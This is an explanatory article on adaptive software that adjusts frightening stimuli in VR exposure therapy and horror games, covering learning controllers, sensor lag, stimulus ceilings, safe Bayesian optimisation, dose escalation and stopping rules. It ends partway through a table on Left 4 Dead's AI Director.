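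A 280-second session shows 14 of the 486 possible spiders, or about 3 per cent. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues write that the software makes its first changes at random and adapts to each person without prior assumptions or knowledge. It apparently began untrained with every volunteer and learned from trials on that person.

The basic version of Q-learning learns slowly from those trials because its table treats each spider separately. If a red spider becomes more frightening when it jumps, the table records this only for that spider, not for a black one. Most spiders in a short session are new, so the software often has no relevant data from earlier trials.

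The software also keeps trying random changes after it has learned something. If it chooses 5 per cent of changes at random, about half of all sessions will include at least one. Roughly half of the changes available from a moderately frightening spider make it more frightening. A random increase does little harm to someone who is calm, but it is just as likely to be given to someone whose fear reading is already 9. An easy remedy is to allow only milder random changes once the reading is at or above the target, although the software would then learn less about strong stimuli.

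The 2021 simulation suggests roughly how many trials the method needs. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues created 100 simulated people, each a formula that turned a spider's features into a stress level. They based the formulas on a survey in which 194 people with a fear of spiders rated what frightened them. The software then searched for a spider that produced a chosen stress level. The table shows the results for high targets, from 7 to 9.

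| Starting spider and method | Spiders shown, on average | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest, learning from a table of random values | 33 | 90% |
| Mildest, learning from a table of zeros | 29 | 53% |
| Mildest, purely random changes | 40 | 82% |
| Strongest, learning from a table of random values | 5 | 99% |

Showing 33 spiders for 20 seconds each would take 11 minutes, but the Alberta volunteers spent 140 seconds on the high target, enough time for seven. Learning was also only moderately faster than changing the spider at random. The study with volunteers compared learning to fixed rules but not to random changes, so some of the rise in their fear may have come from starting with the mildest spider, since any change from there makes the spider more intense.

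Starting with the strongest spider reaches a high level of stress quickly, and Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues suggest that it might be ideal for high targets, but for a patient it would amount to flooding. As the bottom row shows, starting with a mild one takes about seven times as many spiders in the simulation, but the patient meets the milder ones first.

Changing one feature by one step at a time also limits the damage from a bad guess, though equal steps in the settings are not equal steps in fear. For one of the simulated people, the formula was

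stress = 1.37 × (0.97 × leg movement style + 0.87 × amount of movement + 0.07 × closeness + 0.63 × size + 0.67 × hair + 0.77 × colour)

Raising the spider's leg movement by one level adds 1.3 points, while bringing it one level closer adds 0.1. A real person may react even less evenly. Someone might tolerate a large spider and a jumping spider but panic at a large one that jumps. A formula that only adds up the features cannot represent that reaction.

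Learning from earlier patients could spare each new one much of the trial and error. The 2021 paper proposes carrying over what the software has learned from one person to the next, but does not test this. A designer could also start from the ratings of earlier viewers, as the image models of Pegler and colleagues do. Pegler and colleagues caution that such a model may rely on arbitrary shortcuts in the pictures, so clinicians need to check that its predictions depend on relevant features of the spider. What frightened earlier patients may also not frighten the next one, so the software should use their data as a first guess and drop it quickly when the new patient reacts differently.

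### Acting before the reaction shows

Skin conductance level takes tens of seconds to follow a change in arousal, but the Alberta controller acts every 20 seconds. The invented example below shows what can happen when the reading lags 30 seconds behind the person's distress. Each change in intensity immediately moves distress by 2 points. The controller raises intensity when the reading is below 7, lowers it when the reading is above 7, and makes no change at 7.

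| Time in seconds | Reading | Controller | Actual distress after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Up | 7 |
| 20 | 5 | Up | 9 |
| 40 | 7 | Hold | 9 |
| 60 | 9 | Down | 7 |
| 80 | 9 | Down | 5 |
| 100 | 7 | Hold | 5 |
| 120 | 5 | Up | 7 |

The first increase brings the person to the target. After 20 seconds the reading has not caught up, so the controller makes a second increase. At 40 seconds the reading matches the target, but the person is at 9. The cycle repeats from 120 seconds, and the person spends a third of the session at 9. Average distress over a full cycle is 7, so anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the controller had worked perfectly.

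Waiting 40 seconds between changes solves the problem in this example, because the controller would stop when the reading reached 7. But a 280-second session would then show only seven spiders, leaving even less time for learning. Smaller steps also help. If each change moved distress by 1 point, the peak would be 8, although the swings would continue.

A better compromise is to make the controller wait before increasing the intensity but let it reduce the intensity at any time. This protects the patient during increases, but because the body's response lags, the controller may keep reducing the intensity after the patient has calmed down, making the exposure too weak. A designer can estimate the lag for each patient by making one mild change at the start and timing the response. Asking the patient for a rating avoids the body's delay but interrupts the exposure.

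### A goal with no upper limit

So far the controller has had a target, but *Evolving synthetic images for the control of affective experience* (Valevicius, Haddad and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2024) describes a system designed to produce images that frighten a particular person as much as possible. The researchers wanted a reliable way to frighten people so that they could study which parts of the brain produce the conscious feeling of fear.

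Twenty people looked at images from an AI image generator and rated how much fear they felt on a 10-point scale, while a wearable device recorded their skin conductance. The images came in generations of eight. After each generation, an evolutionary algorithm combined the numerical descriptions of the images, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and the generator turned the new descriptions into the next eight images. This went on for ten generations in each of three conditions:

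- In one, the score was the person's own fear rating.
- In another, it was the skin conductance response, the brief rise that follows an event.
- In the control condition, the scores were random numbers.

At first, the algorithm searched across all 768 numbers that the generator used to describe each image, and it did not settle on any kind of image. The researchers therefore analysed 2,700 pictures of animals and restricted the search to the 80 main ways in which those pictures varied. Within this smaller space, which contained only animals, the algorithm settled on a type of image in about six generations.

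Selecting images by their fear ratings made them more frightening. Over the last three generations, people rated them about 1.7 points higher than the control images. Images selected by skin conductance ended within 0.05 points of the control images. But both kinds of selection led mostly to insect-like animals, while random selection tended to lead to mammals. Valevicius and colleagues conclude that the images selected by skin conductance belonged to categories people commonly fear but lacked whatever makes an image consciously frightening.

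Another explanation is that the skin signal was too noisy to guide the search well. A wearable sensor picks up movement, and skin responses tend to weaken over a long series of pictures. The search drifted towards insects, which suggests that the signal carried some information, but possibly not enough to distinguish a mildly unpleasant insect from a terrifying one. Under either explanation, the system could have raised the signal without raising fear.

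Skoltech's *Researchers developed a neural network-based approach for analyzing scary personal experiences* (2026) announces the journal version of the experiment and presents the method as a tool for overcoming phobias. Gurgen Soghoyan, one of the researchers, says that images of a given intensity would be valuable for treatment. Instead of aiming for a given intensity, however, the experiment searched for the highest scores and stopped after ten generations because the researchers had set that number. It did not treat anyone, and a method that keeps finding more frightening images could hinder a patient's treatment as easily as help it.

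The remedy is a small change to the score. Instead of selecting the images with the highest ratings, the algorithm could favour those closest to a rating chosen beforehand:

score = −|rating − target|

With a target of 4, an image rated 9 would score −5 and have little influence on the next generation. The patient would still have seen it once, because the algorithm can get a rating only by showing the image. This version would also be of little use to the neuroscientists, who need strong fear. With ratings, a viewer who has had enough can give low numbers to steer the search away from what frightens them. This would be harder with brain scans, which Skoltech reports the researchers plan to use next to guide the images.

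### Capping the stimulus

Better rewards and slower changes make overshoot less likely. A formal limit instead rules out certain choices or caps how often the software may push distress above a set level. Researchers have used step limits and stimulus ceilings when frightening people, but none of the studies of spider systems compared the same system with and without these limits. None of those systems uses constrained learning, safe Bayesian optimisation or dose escalation.

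A stimulus ceiling is the simplest limit. The therapist chooses a set of permitted stimuli, and the software may pick only from that set:

choose spider *x* only if *x* is in the permitted set *A*

In the Alberta system, banning jumping spiders and spiders that come very close would reduce the 486 possibilities to 216. The rule still works if an electrode falls off, because it doesn't depend on any reading. A therapist can also inspect the permitted spiders in advance, or at least the most intense ones. The image experiment also had a limit of sorts, because its search was restricted to animal pictures, though the researchers added that restriction to make the search work.

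Separate limits on each feature may still allow a frightening combination, so the designer could also cap the total number of steps, for example at 6 of the 11 between the mildest spider and the strongest. But for the simulated person above, spiders with six steps produce stress levels from 3.9 to 7.2, depending on which features the software has turned up. A limit on size also doesn't protect someone who dreads small, fast spiders.

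A ceiling that protects the most fearful patient will make treatment too weak for others. Therapists can raise it between sessions as they learn more. The software should not be able to, because the ceiling would then be one more setting for the controller to adjust.

### Limiting distress while the software learns

Constrained reinforcement learning separates what the software should achieve from what it must avoid. In a common form, the software looks for the way of choosing stimuli that does the following:

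maximise expected benefit, subject to expected distress ≤ *d*

This improves on a single reward because benefit cannot buy unlimited distress. One standard method gives distress a price, which rises while the software is over the limit and falls while it is under. The score then becomes

score = benefit − price × (distress − *d*)

The word "expected" hides a serious weakness. A patient whose distress is 5 in nine sessions and 10 in the tenth has an average of 5.5. With a limit of 7, the software has obeyed the rule, although one session took the patient as high as the scale goes. A stricter rule applies to every moment:

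distress ≤ *d* throughout, whatever happens

Nobody can guarantee that a real patient's distress will never exceed *d*, because a harmless-looking detail can set off a flashback. The only certain way to stay within the limit is to show nothing frightening. A workable compromise is to limit how often distress may exceed *d*, for example to 5 per cent of sessions. That would permit 50 sessions above the limit in a clinic that runs 1,000, so the therapist also needs a plan for them.

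Another difficulty is that the penalty for distress rises only after the software has exceeded the limit, so the earliest patients would be exposed to too much distress before the penalty was high enough to protect later ones. Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues argue that a clinical system has to be safe while it explores as well as after it has learned, and they list constrained optimisation among the measures for future work. A designer could train the software on simulated patients first, but the simulated people in the 2021 study reacted to a given spider in exactly the same way every time. They never got used to it, looked away or grew tired.

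The software also needs a measure of benefit, and closeness to a target level of arousal is a poor one. A fall in the patient's expectation of harm might be better, but the therapist would have to ask about it between exposures, so the software would have far less data to learn from than a sensor provides.

### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Safe Bayesian optimisation is designed to respect a limit from the first trial. It starts with options already known to be safe and moves outward only where its predictions, including their uncertainty, stay within the limit. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, state the problem as

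maximise *f*(*x*), subject to *g*(*x*) ≥ *h*

where *x* is a treatment, *f* its benefit, *g* its safety and *h* the lowest acceptable safety. Their method has two stages. It first maps the safe region by testing options that are likely to extend it, and then looks for the most beneficial option inside. In a clinic, the first stage could consist only of asking patients how comfortable a treatment is. For a patient with a spider phobia, it might mean collecting distress ratings for mild spiders before any attempt to work out which spider helps most.

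With distress, high numbers are the dangerous ones, so the test has to run in the other direction. *BOATS* (2024), an engineering paper on controlling thermoacoustic systems, uses the form needed here:

predicted value + 2 × standard deviation < limit

Suppose the limit is 70 on SUDS. A spider with a predicted rating of 50 and a standard deviation of 8 has an upper bound of 66, so the software may show it. A spider with a predicted rating of 45 and a standard deviation of 15 has an upper bound of 75, so the software must leave it out for now, even though its predicted rating is lower. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation may choose a stimulus because its rating is uncertain, but the safe version can do this only when the upper bound is below the limit.

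Researchers have tried the method on patients, but not in treatments that provoke fear. Sui and colleagues used it to adjust electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in people with spinal cord injuries. They report that it explored a larger safe region than expert physicians did and found a better way to stimulate. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a later version, in which the software chose which electrodes to use on a patient and therapists supervised every trial. Sensors recorded how selectively each setting activated the muscles, while the patient and the therapists scored its safety.

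Before the software made any choices, it received data from 132 trials with the settings therapists normally used. Each stimulation lasted 0.8 seconds. Showing 132 spiders for 20 seconds each would take 44 minutes, and by then the patient's reactions would have changed. Exposure therapy is meant to change them, but the method assumes that the function it is exploring stays fixed. A spider rated 60 at the start might be rated 30 by the end, or 80 after a bad scare. The software would have to give old ratings less weight, which would increase its uncertainty and reduce the number of spiders it may show.

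The guarantees are also weaker in practice than in theory. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) examines SafeOpt, the best-known method of this kind, and methods derived from it. Their guarantees require an upper limit on how complicated the unknown function can be, which is very difficult to derive from ordinary knowledge. As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every existing implementation had replaced the proper uncertainty bounds with rules of thumb, and so lost the guarantee. But very cautious bounds can stop the search from exploring at all.

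Fiedler and colleagues propose a version that needs a simpler assumption, a maximum rate at which the outcome can change between neighbouring options. For spiders, the rule might look like this:

highest possible distress = distress at a tested spider + *L* × number of steps away

If a tested spider rates 50 and *L* is 15, a spider one step away can reach at most 65 and is allowed under a limit of 70. A spider two steps away could reach 80, so it isn't allowed yet. The calculation is easy for a therapist to follow, but it fails if *L* is too low. If a patient's distress rises by 40 points when the spider starts to jump, the supposedly safe step takes them to 90. Raising *L* to 40 for this patient would rule out every step from that spider.

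There may also be no safe route to the most useful stimulus, because, as Sui and colleagues point out, unsafe options can separate the region containing the best option from the starting one. The algorithm cannot cross such a gap, though a patient and therapist might knowingly decide to. FFG describes the Vienna project's plan as ensuring safety while using Bayesian optimisation, but does not specify a limit.

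### Dose escalation

Drug trials have long dealt with a similar problem, because doctors have to find a useful dose of a new drug without knowing how much people can tolerate. A traditional rule, called 3+3, works as follows:

1. Give the lowest dose to three people and wait to see whether any of them has a severe side effect.
2. If none does, give the next dose to three new people.
3. If one does, give the same dose to three more. Go up only if none of these three has a severe side effect.
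4. If two or more people at a dose have severe side effects, stop and treat the dose below as the highest tolerable one.

Developers of fear software could use the rule to set an initial limit on stimulus intensity. They would define severe distress, test one level of the stimulus library on three people, and check on all three the next day before anyone tried the next level. The wait is an advantage because a controller, which reacts to what happens within seconds, would miss a patient who left the session calm and then could not sleep.

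Groups this small miss a lot, however. If a level severely distresses one person in five, the chance that the rule will still allow the next level is

0.8³ + (3 × 0.2 × 0.8²) × 0.8³ = 0.71

So the rule would go past that level about seven times in ten, and 17 per cent of the time it would go past even a level that severely distressed half of all patients. The result also describes a group, so knowing that five others could bear level 2 is little help to the person who cannot.

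A therapist could apply the same principle to a single patient over time, raising the intensity by one level only after an exposure at the current level and a check the next day. This would take days, whereas the spider systems take minutes. Therapists already move up a fear hierarchy in a similar way, but here the therapist would also write down in advance what would count as a reason not to go on.

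### A limit on the wrong signal

All the limits except a stimulus ceiling need some measure of distress. When that measure is wrong, the software can respect the limit perfectly while the patient goes far beyond it. The basic relationship is

actual distress ≤ reading + largest possible error

To keep actual distress at or below 7 when readings can be 3 points too low, the software has to keep the reading at or below 4. For the person whose skin conductance cannot rise high enough to score more than 4.4, the reading would never reach a limit of 7. In full panic their distress is 10, so the error is 5.6. Protecting them would require a limit of 7 − 5.6 = 1.4, which would stop most other patients' sessions almost as soon as the first spider appeared. If an electrode can come loose, the error has no useful maximum, and no limit on the reading is low enough.

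More sophisticated mathematics does not remove this problem. The guarantee from safe Bayesian optimisation covers only the quantity it receives, such as skin conductance, and not the patient's fear. An effective optimiser could even make the problem worse. If one kind of spider makes a patient freeze and lowers the reading, the software will classify that spider as safe and can then use it.

Direct evidence shows that bodily signals do not always match felt fear. In the image experiment, selecting images by skin response did not raise fear ratings. Japan's medical research agency, AMED (2019), describes a brain-imaging study in which amygdala activity predicted the strength of bodily fear responses, while prefrontal cortex activity predicted how afraid people said they were.

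The spinal stimulation study provides a better model for software that frightens people. Its software used muscle sensors to estimate how well the treatment was working, while the patient and therapists provided the safety score. A spider system could likewise use sensors to help choose the next spider and a separate distress rating to decide whether to allow it. Patients can misjudge or understate their distress, so a therapist's score should also be able to block an increase. At home, without a therapist, the patient's rating would be the only independent check, which is a reason to set a lower limit on intensity there.

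## Rules for stepping down and stopping

The software needs stopping rules because limits on what it may choose don't help a patient who is already overwhelmed. Stopping rules are conditions set in advance that end an exposure, a session or a whole programme. Treatment protocols are most specific about ending a single exposure.

### Ending one exposure

Bunnell, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Efficacy of a Telehealth-Based Virtual Reality Clinic in Treating Adults*, treated people in Florida who feared dogs, snakes or spiders. Patients met a therapist online, and about half of them used a shared virtual clinic where the therapist could make animals appear. They rated their anxiety from 1 to 100 every five minutes. An exposure continued until one of these conditions was met:

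- The patient's anxiety had halved from its peak. The patient then moved on to the next item in the fear hierarchy.
- The patient expressed a new belief strong enough to compete with the expected threat.
- 35 minutes had passed.

The therapist and patient then discussed the exposure and practised a breathing exercise.

Stopping when distress has fallen to half its peak adjusts the target to each person, but someone who peaks at 90 can finish at 45, while someone who peaks at 30 has to get down to 15. A fixed level sets the same target for everyone but requires a larger drop from people who peak higher. The trial protocol *Efficacy of virtual reality exposure therapy for treatment of dental phobia* calls for repeating each scene until distress is 2 or less out of 10, so a patient who peaks at 9 has to come down by at least 7 points, and one who peaks at 3 by at least 1. Someone stuck at 5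 would never finish, so a fixed level also needs a time limit.

The condition about beliefs was added later. The trial's protocol, *Examining a Telemedicine-Based Virtual Reality Clinic in Treating Adults With Specific Phobia* (Schuler, Ong and colleagues, 2025), includes only the 50 per cent fall and the 35 minutes. The new condition allows an exposure to end while the patient is still afraid, as recommended in the inhibitory learning approach. It is hard to automate because a therapist has to judge how strong the belief is. Software could instead ask the patient to estimate the chance of the feared event before and after the exposure.

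Another solution is to end an exposure once it has tested what the person fears will happen. In *Virtual reality exposure therapy for adolescents with fear of public speaking*, participants give speeches of one or two minutes, each designed to test whether the particular disaster they expect happens. The exposure ends with the speech, whether or not the speaker has calmed down.

A time limit works even when every sensor has failed, but researchers often choose its length for reasons unrelated to how fast fear falls. A drug trial, *Effects of the histone deacetylase inhibitor valproic acid*, showed people with spider phobia ten scenes of three minutes each. The researchers kept the exposure brief so that the drug would have room to improve on it. In *Virtual Reality Therapy for People With Epilepsy and Related Anxiety*, home exposures last about five minutes, to stay under the 10 minutes recommended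 for limiting motion sickness. People with specific phobias can take about 20 minutes to begin calming down, so an exposure this short may end close to peak fear.

None of these studies compared stopping rules. In the Florida trial, 15 of the 21 people the therapist interviewed at the end no longer met the criteria for a phobia, even a mild one. But both groups used the same stopping rules, and only 28 of the 54 participants completed the final questionnaires. The best evidence for any of the rules is the comparison that Craske and colleagues cite, which favoured continuing until the patient thought the feared outcome very unlikely.

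### Ending a session

A response ceiling is the level of measured distress at which the system must step down or stop. Mohamed and colleagues set the ceiling in their spider software at a heart rate of 120 beats a minute. They chose 120 as the top of the normal adult range, although doctors usually put the top of the resting range at 100.

A fixed ceiling also becomes less sensitive over a course of treatment. Participants' average heart rate was 118 in the first session and 87 in the seventh, so the ceiling of 120 was 2 beats above the average at the start and 33 above it at the end. It would interrupt many people in the first session and miss a sudden jump of 30 beats from the average in the last one.

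The paper's other rule prompts a breathing exercise when heart rate stays one standard deviation above the person's own baseline. This rule is very sensitive. If someone's resting rate averages 75 beats per minute with a standard deviation of 3, a sustained rate of 78 triggers it. Almost any useful exposure would do the same, which is tolerable only because the exercise is a short pause.

Degenhard and colleagues, who treated hospital patients with complex PTSD, took a continuous rise in skin conductance as a sign that the exposure was too demanding, and a return to earlier levels as a sign that the patient was getting used to it. Tracking the direction of change is better than using a fixed ceiling in that a high reading may be a reason to continue if it is falling, and a lower one may be a reason to step down if it keeps rising. The researchers did not rely on the sensor alone, since a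 patient might show high arousal just from feeling cold.

Some reasons to stop may not show up in arousal. A patient who dissociates (feels detached from themselves or their surroundings) may sit still and look calm. Headsets can make this harder to notice, as one of the therapists found that the goggles hid patients' facial expressions and made it harder to stay emotionally in touch with them. Both therapists talked with patients throughout the exposure. Most patients still knew they were in a simulation, even during strong reactions, which helped the therapists keep working with them. If a patient stops answering, the therapist or the software should therefore stop the exposure, whatever the sensors show.

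A panic attack is easier to detect, but it is harder to tell whether the session should stop because of it. Someone with panic disorder may need to learn that panic passes, and may have agreed to continue through an attack. If the person has not agreed to this and no therapist is involved, the software has little basis for continuing.

VR sickness needs a different response from fear, because making a virtual spider smaller doesn't relieve nausea caused by the headset. Sweating, dizziness and nausea can also come from anxiety, so the software has to ask the user about them. Bunnell and colleagues told patients to report nausea or dizziness and planned a 5- to 10-minute break for the symptoms to pass. Sickness was mild on average, at 8.4 on a scale from 6 to 27.

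### The Alberta stop

The automatic stop that Mahmoudi-Nejad and colleagues built into their system presumably triggers at a reading of 10, the top of their scale.

The paper's maximum of 8 for all the volunteers must be a score on that scale, not a reading in microsiemens. Someone who rests at 2 microsiemens would score only 3.3 at 8 microsiemens, but average scores in the high phase rose to about 6.

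But at least three volunteers exceeded this maximum, according to the paper's table of peak readings. The only volunteer in one group peaked at 9, and two groups of four had average peaks of 8.25, so each of those groups included at least one person above 8. Someone in them could have reached 10, since peaks of 10, 8, 8 and 7 average 8.25. However, the researchers mention no interrupted session, and their main analysis includes all 22 volunteers, so the stop was apparently never triggered.

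The study therefore gives no evidence that the stop works. The volunteers had no spider phobia, so they were less likely than patients to need it. A ceiling of 9 would probably have stopped at least one session and let the researchers see what happened next.

Programmers can check the code by feeding it recordings in which the signal rises to the ceiling, drops out or freezes. Finding the right ceiling for each person is harder. The researchers note that they could have estimated each volunteer's upper limit from a startle, but they decided against it to avoid causing more distress. Suppose someone rests at 2 microsiemens and reaches 10 when startled. A ceiling at 90 per cent of that range would be

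2 + 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 9.2 microsiemens

This is less than half the 20 microsiemens that the Alberta software assumes. A brief startle may not show how high the level can go during prolonged fear, but underestimating that maximum would stop the session too early rather than too late.

### What false alarms cost

A lower ceiling will also stop more sessions in which nothing is wrong. Suppose a detector checks the patient every 30 seconds for 20 minutes, which makes 40 checks. If it wrongly raises an alarm with probability *p* at each check, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

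1 − (1 − *p*)⁴⁰

If the detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of calm moments (*p* = 10 per cent), it would stop 98.5 per cent of harmless sessions early. Even if *p* were 1 per cent, it would stop 33 per cent of them.

Requiring two alarms in a row at the 10 per cent error rate reduces the share to 30 per cent. But both remedies make the detector miss more real trouble. Suppose the detector with the 10 per cent error rate recognises severe distress at 80 per cent of checks, and the distress lasts for two checks. If calm and distressed readings follow bell curves of the same width, raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms to 1 per cent would lower that 80 per cent to about 42 per cent.

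| Rule | Harmless sessions stopped | Brief severe distress caught |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, 10% error rate | 98.5% | 96% |
| One alarm, threshold raised to give a 1% error rate | 33% | 66% |
| Two alarms in a row, 10% error rate | 30% | 64% |

Under these assumptions, the two remedies are almost equally good, and each misses about a third of the brief episodes. Waiting for a second alarm also delays the detection of continuing distress, from an average of 38 seconds under the first rule to 84 seconds under the third.

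Real errors are often not independent. A loose electrode or a hot room can cause false alarms throughout a session. If one person in ten falsely sets off the detector at every check and nobody else ever does, the overall error rate is still 10 per cent, but the detector stops only 10 per cent of harmless sessions. Requiring two alarms in a row would not help these people. They would still be stopped in every session and might never get a useful exposure.

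A better remedy is to respond less drastically to the first alarm. The software could hold the intensity steady and ask for a distress rating, then step down or stop if the rating is high or the patient doesn't answer. At a 10 per cent error rate, 40 checks produce four unnecessary questions on average, or one every five minutes. Patients in the Florida trial gave ratings that often anyway. Stopping immediately would still make sense when the patient has asked to stop or has become unresponsive.

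### What should follow an alarm

If a virtual spider vanishes when the patient's fear peaks, the patient feels immediate relief and may conclude that only the spider's disappearance saved them. Avoidance maintains phobias in the same way, so a stop meant to protect the patient could strengthen the fear. If a raised heart rate triggers the stop, a patient might also discover that they can remove the spider by breathing fast.

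It is unclear how much stopping once at peak fear matters. According to emotional processing theory, the patient misses the fall in fear. According to inhibitory learning theory, stopping at the peak does less harm if the feared event has already failed to happen. The German trial of raised fear did not test the effect of stopping at the peak.

**Pausing** leaves the spider in place without making it more frightening. In Mohamed and colleagues' software, an on-screen cue and a one-second vibration introduce the breathing exercise, and a ring counts down the time. A pause seems the best first response to an alarm that may be false, because the patient can calm down without escaping. It isn't enough for someone who can't bear the current spider.

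**Stepping down** gives that person something easier while keeping them in contact with what they fear. Degenhard and colleagues describe a former soldier they call Robert, who feared crowds. He began with five virtual people 20 metres away and chose to increase the number to fifteen. His skin conductance rose by about 324 per cent, and the sudden change overwhelmed him. The developer then agreed to announce changes in advance, and where appropriate therapists let patients reverse an increase that was too much. By his fifth session, Robert could sit in a virtual café, and he later visited a real one. His case shows that treatment can continue after an overwhelming moment, though a single case can't show that stepping down caused his progress.

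A system should be able to lower intensity in larger steps than it uses to raise it. The Alberta system takes 220 seconds to go from the strongest spider to the mildest, the same time it takes to go up. *Enhancing Therapist Training in the Delivery of Exposure Therapy* describes a simulator with a similar restriction. Every 45 seconds, the therapist in training can move a virtual patient up or down a list of ten tasks by at most two places. That is a reasonable limit on increases, but a real patient in severe distress might need to drop from the ninth task to the first at once.

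**A calm scene** removes the feared thing while the person keeps the headset on. The best evidence on personalized calm scenes comes from *AI-Generated Personalized Visualization of the Safe Place in Virtual Reality* (Griessenauer, Pfannerstill and Probst, 2026). In the study, 60 adults imagined a place where they felt completely safe, then did a stressful task. Half then spent three minutes in a virtual version of their safe place, which AI had generated from their descriptions. The others imagined theirs with their eyes closed.

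Both groups reported feeling more relaxed, and they did not differ significantly then or over the next five days. In both groups, people with more vivid imaginations relaxed more. Among those who used the headset, neither satisfaction with the scene nor the feeling of being there predicted relaxation.

The trial doesn't show how much either method helped, because it had no group that only rested, and people tend to relax once a stressful task is over. It also didn't test calm scenes after a phobic reaction or a flashback. For now, it gives designers no reason to prefer an elaborate generated scene to asking patients to close their eyes and imagine a safe place.

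Scenes that seem calm can also frighten people. In the study by Degenhard and colleagues, the headset's default mountain landscape reminded one former soldier of Afghanistan, and a scene with northern lights distressed some patients while bringing back good memories for others. The researchers replaced these scenes with neutral ones. A patient should choose or approve the calm scene before the first exposure. The patient and therapist should also agree on what will bring the spiders back, because patients could become afraid of calming down if the spiders return automatically as soon as their heart rate falls.

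**A sudden end** is right when the headset itself is the problem, or when the patient is unresponsive or may be having a seizure, but it is also the response most like escape. If the patient recovers and is willing, a short return to something much milder could keep the day from ending with an escape. This follows from both theories of exposure, but none of these studies tested it.

### Ending a programme

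Therapists usually end a programme because the patient has improved. *Tracking Symptom Change Across Therapy Sessions in Virtual Reality Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* describes a strict rule for when people with paranoid thoughts could finish early. Patients had to rate their distress at 0 in two consecutive sessions while facing situations that had previously triggered their paranoia. The therapist also had to check that the improvement was lasting and get a supervisor's agreement. Patients who had already reached their goals in daily life could sometimes finish without those ratings.

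Rules for ending a programme that is going badly are less developed. In the Florida trial, researchers withdrew participants who developed suicidal or homicidal thoughts, hallucinations or light-sensitive seizures. They also withdrew people who changed their psychiatric medication, began other therapy or moved out of state, but these criteria have more to do with running a trial than with harm from exposure. When someone left the trial, the team tried to refer them to a local therapist.

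None of these criteria covers a gradual rise in anxiety or depression, but the trial's results suggest that such a criterion might be useful. In the virtual reality group, average general anxiety rose from 6.0 out of 21 at the start to 7.1 at the end, and average depression rose from 4.6 to 7.4 out of 27. Bunnell and colleagues nevertheless describe both scores as falling. The rise doesn't establish that anyone got worse, because the first averages cover 29 people and the last only 14, and those who stayed may have been more anxious from the beginning. But Bunnell and colleagues report these scores only for the start and the end, so the therapist could not have used them to notice a rise in between.

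A loop confined to one session can't detect this kind of change, or a delayed reaction to a single exposure. Degenhard and colleagues saw patients who reacted little during a session but had strong after-effects days later. Another patient, called Marc in the paper, controlled his own exposure and asked for rapid increases. He became severely overaroused and was fatigued for days, so the therapist took back control. With some other patients, therapists limited the number of changes per session because they could not predict the after-effects.

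These patients were in hospital, where staff could help them. At home, the software or a therapist would have to ask patients whether they had trouble afterwards. The epilepsy protocol collects another distress rating ten minutes after each exposure, which can show slow recovery but is too early to detect a sleepless night. Researchers could use the protocol's daily video calls to ask about the previous night before they start the next exposure.

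A rule about worsening also needs a threshold, and it too can produce false alarms. The 7.53-point threshold that Jayawickreme and colleagues used for one PTSD interview is a single standard error, so a patient who hasn't changed has about a 16 per cent chance of exceeding it at any one comparison. Multiplying the threshold by 1.96 reduces that chance to 2.5 per cent, but a patient could then get 14 points worse before the rule applied.

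Two thresholds would work better here. A rise of 8 points could prompt a conversation before the next exposure, and a rise of 15 could suspend exposure until a therapist reviews the case. A patient who reports new suicidal thoughts needs help immediately, whatever the score.

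## How horror games raise and lower fear

How much fear a horror game should cause depends mostly on how much the player enjoys, because the game isn't treating symptoms. Some of the best evidence on how much fear people enjoy comes from haunted houses with live actors.

### How much fear people enjoy

In 2020 Marc Malmdorf Andersen of Aarhus University and colleagues published *Playing With Fear*, a study of 110 people aged 12 to 57 who visited a haunted house in Denmark. The visitors wore heart rate monitors as they walked through rooms where actors ambushed them, including a man wearing a pig's head and carrying a chainsaw. Cameras recorded them at the most frightening points. Afterwards the visitors rated their fear and enjoyment for the whole visit and for three jump scares.

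*Not too scary, not too tame* (Warren, 2020) found that people enjoyed a scare more the more it frightened them, up to a fear rating of about 6 on a scale from 0 to 9. Beyond that, enjoyment tended to fall. Low enjoyment can therefore mean that a scare was too tame or too strong, so asking players only whether they are having fun doesn't show whether a game should become more or less frightening.

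Large swings in heart rate over the visit increased steadily with fear. Enjoyment peaked when small swings over a few seconds were at a moderate level, as it did when fear was at a moderate level.

The peak at 6 is an average, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear* notes that the line between fun and unpleasant varies from person to person. If half the players enjoyed a 4 most and the other half an 8, a game that held everyone at 6 would suit nobody. The visitors also chose to go to a haunted house, so the sample probably left out most people who hate being frightened. The study didn't test whether the curve holds for video games, where players sit at home and can pause.

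A larger study in 2025 found a similar relationship between fear and enjoyment. Yuting Zhan and Xu Ding took 216 adults with different levels of depressive symptoms through a haunted attraction and asked for ratings after each scene. Petrova (2025), in *Controlled fear might temporarily alter brain patterns linked to depression*, reports that enjoyment peaked at a higher level of fear in people with moderate depression than in people with minimal symptoms. In people with severe symptoms, enjoyment varied less with fear.

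The moderately depressed group also had the strongest cortisol response. The level of fear people enjoy most is therefore not necessarily the easiest on their bodies, and designers shouldn't treat it as a safety limit. The study did not control for how much horror people had watched before, which might also affect how much fear they enjoy.

Results from film research differ slightly. *Scientists are discovering more and more about the spooky psychology* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey in which nearly 600 people reacted to short horror scenes. More fear went with more enjoyment, but strong disgust tended to reduce enjoyment. Short clips may not be frightening enough to reach the point where more fear reduces enjoyment. The disgust finding matters for games that use spiders, which many people find more disgusting than frightening. A game that adds more spiders whenever the player seems calm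 could become less enjoyable without becoming much scarier.

### A limit built into the pacing

*Left 4 Dead*, Valve's zombie game for four players, limits intensity without body sensors. Software called the AI Director decides when and where most of the zombies appear. The Director keeps a running estimate of each player's "emotional intensity" based on what happens in the game, according to Booth's *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead*, a 2009 account from inside Valve.

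The estimate goes up when zombies injure the player, in proportion to the damage, and when the player collapses or gets dragged off a ledge. It also goes up when a zombie dies nearby, by more the closer it was. It falls back towards zero over time, but not while zombies are attacking. The Director uses the estimates to move through four phases:

| Phase | What the Director does | When the phase ends |
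|---|---|---|
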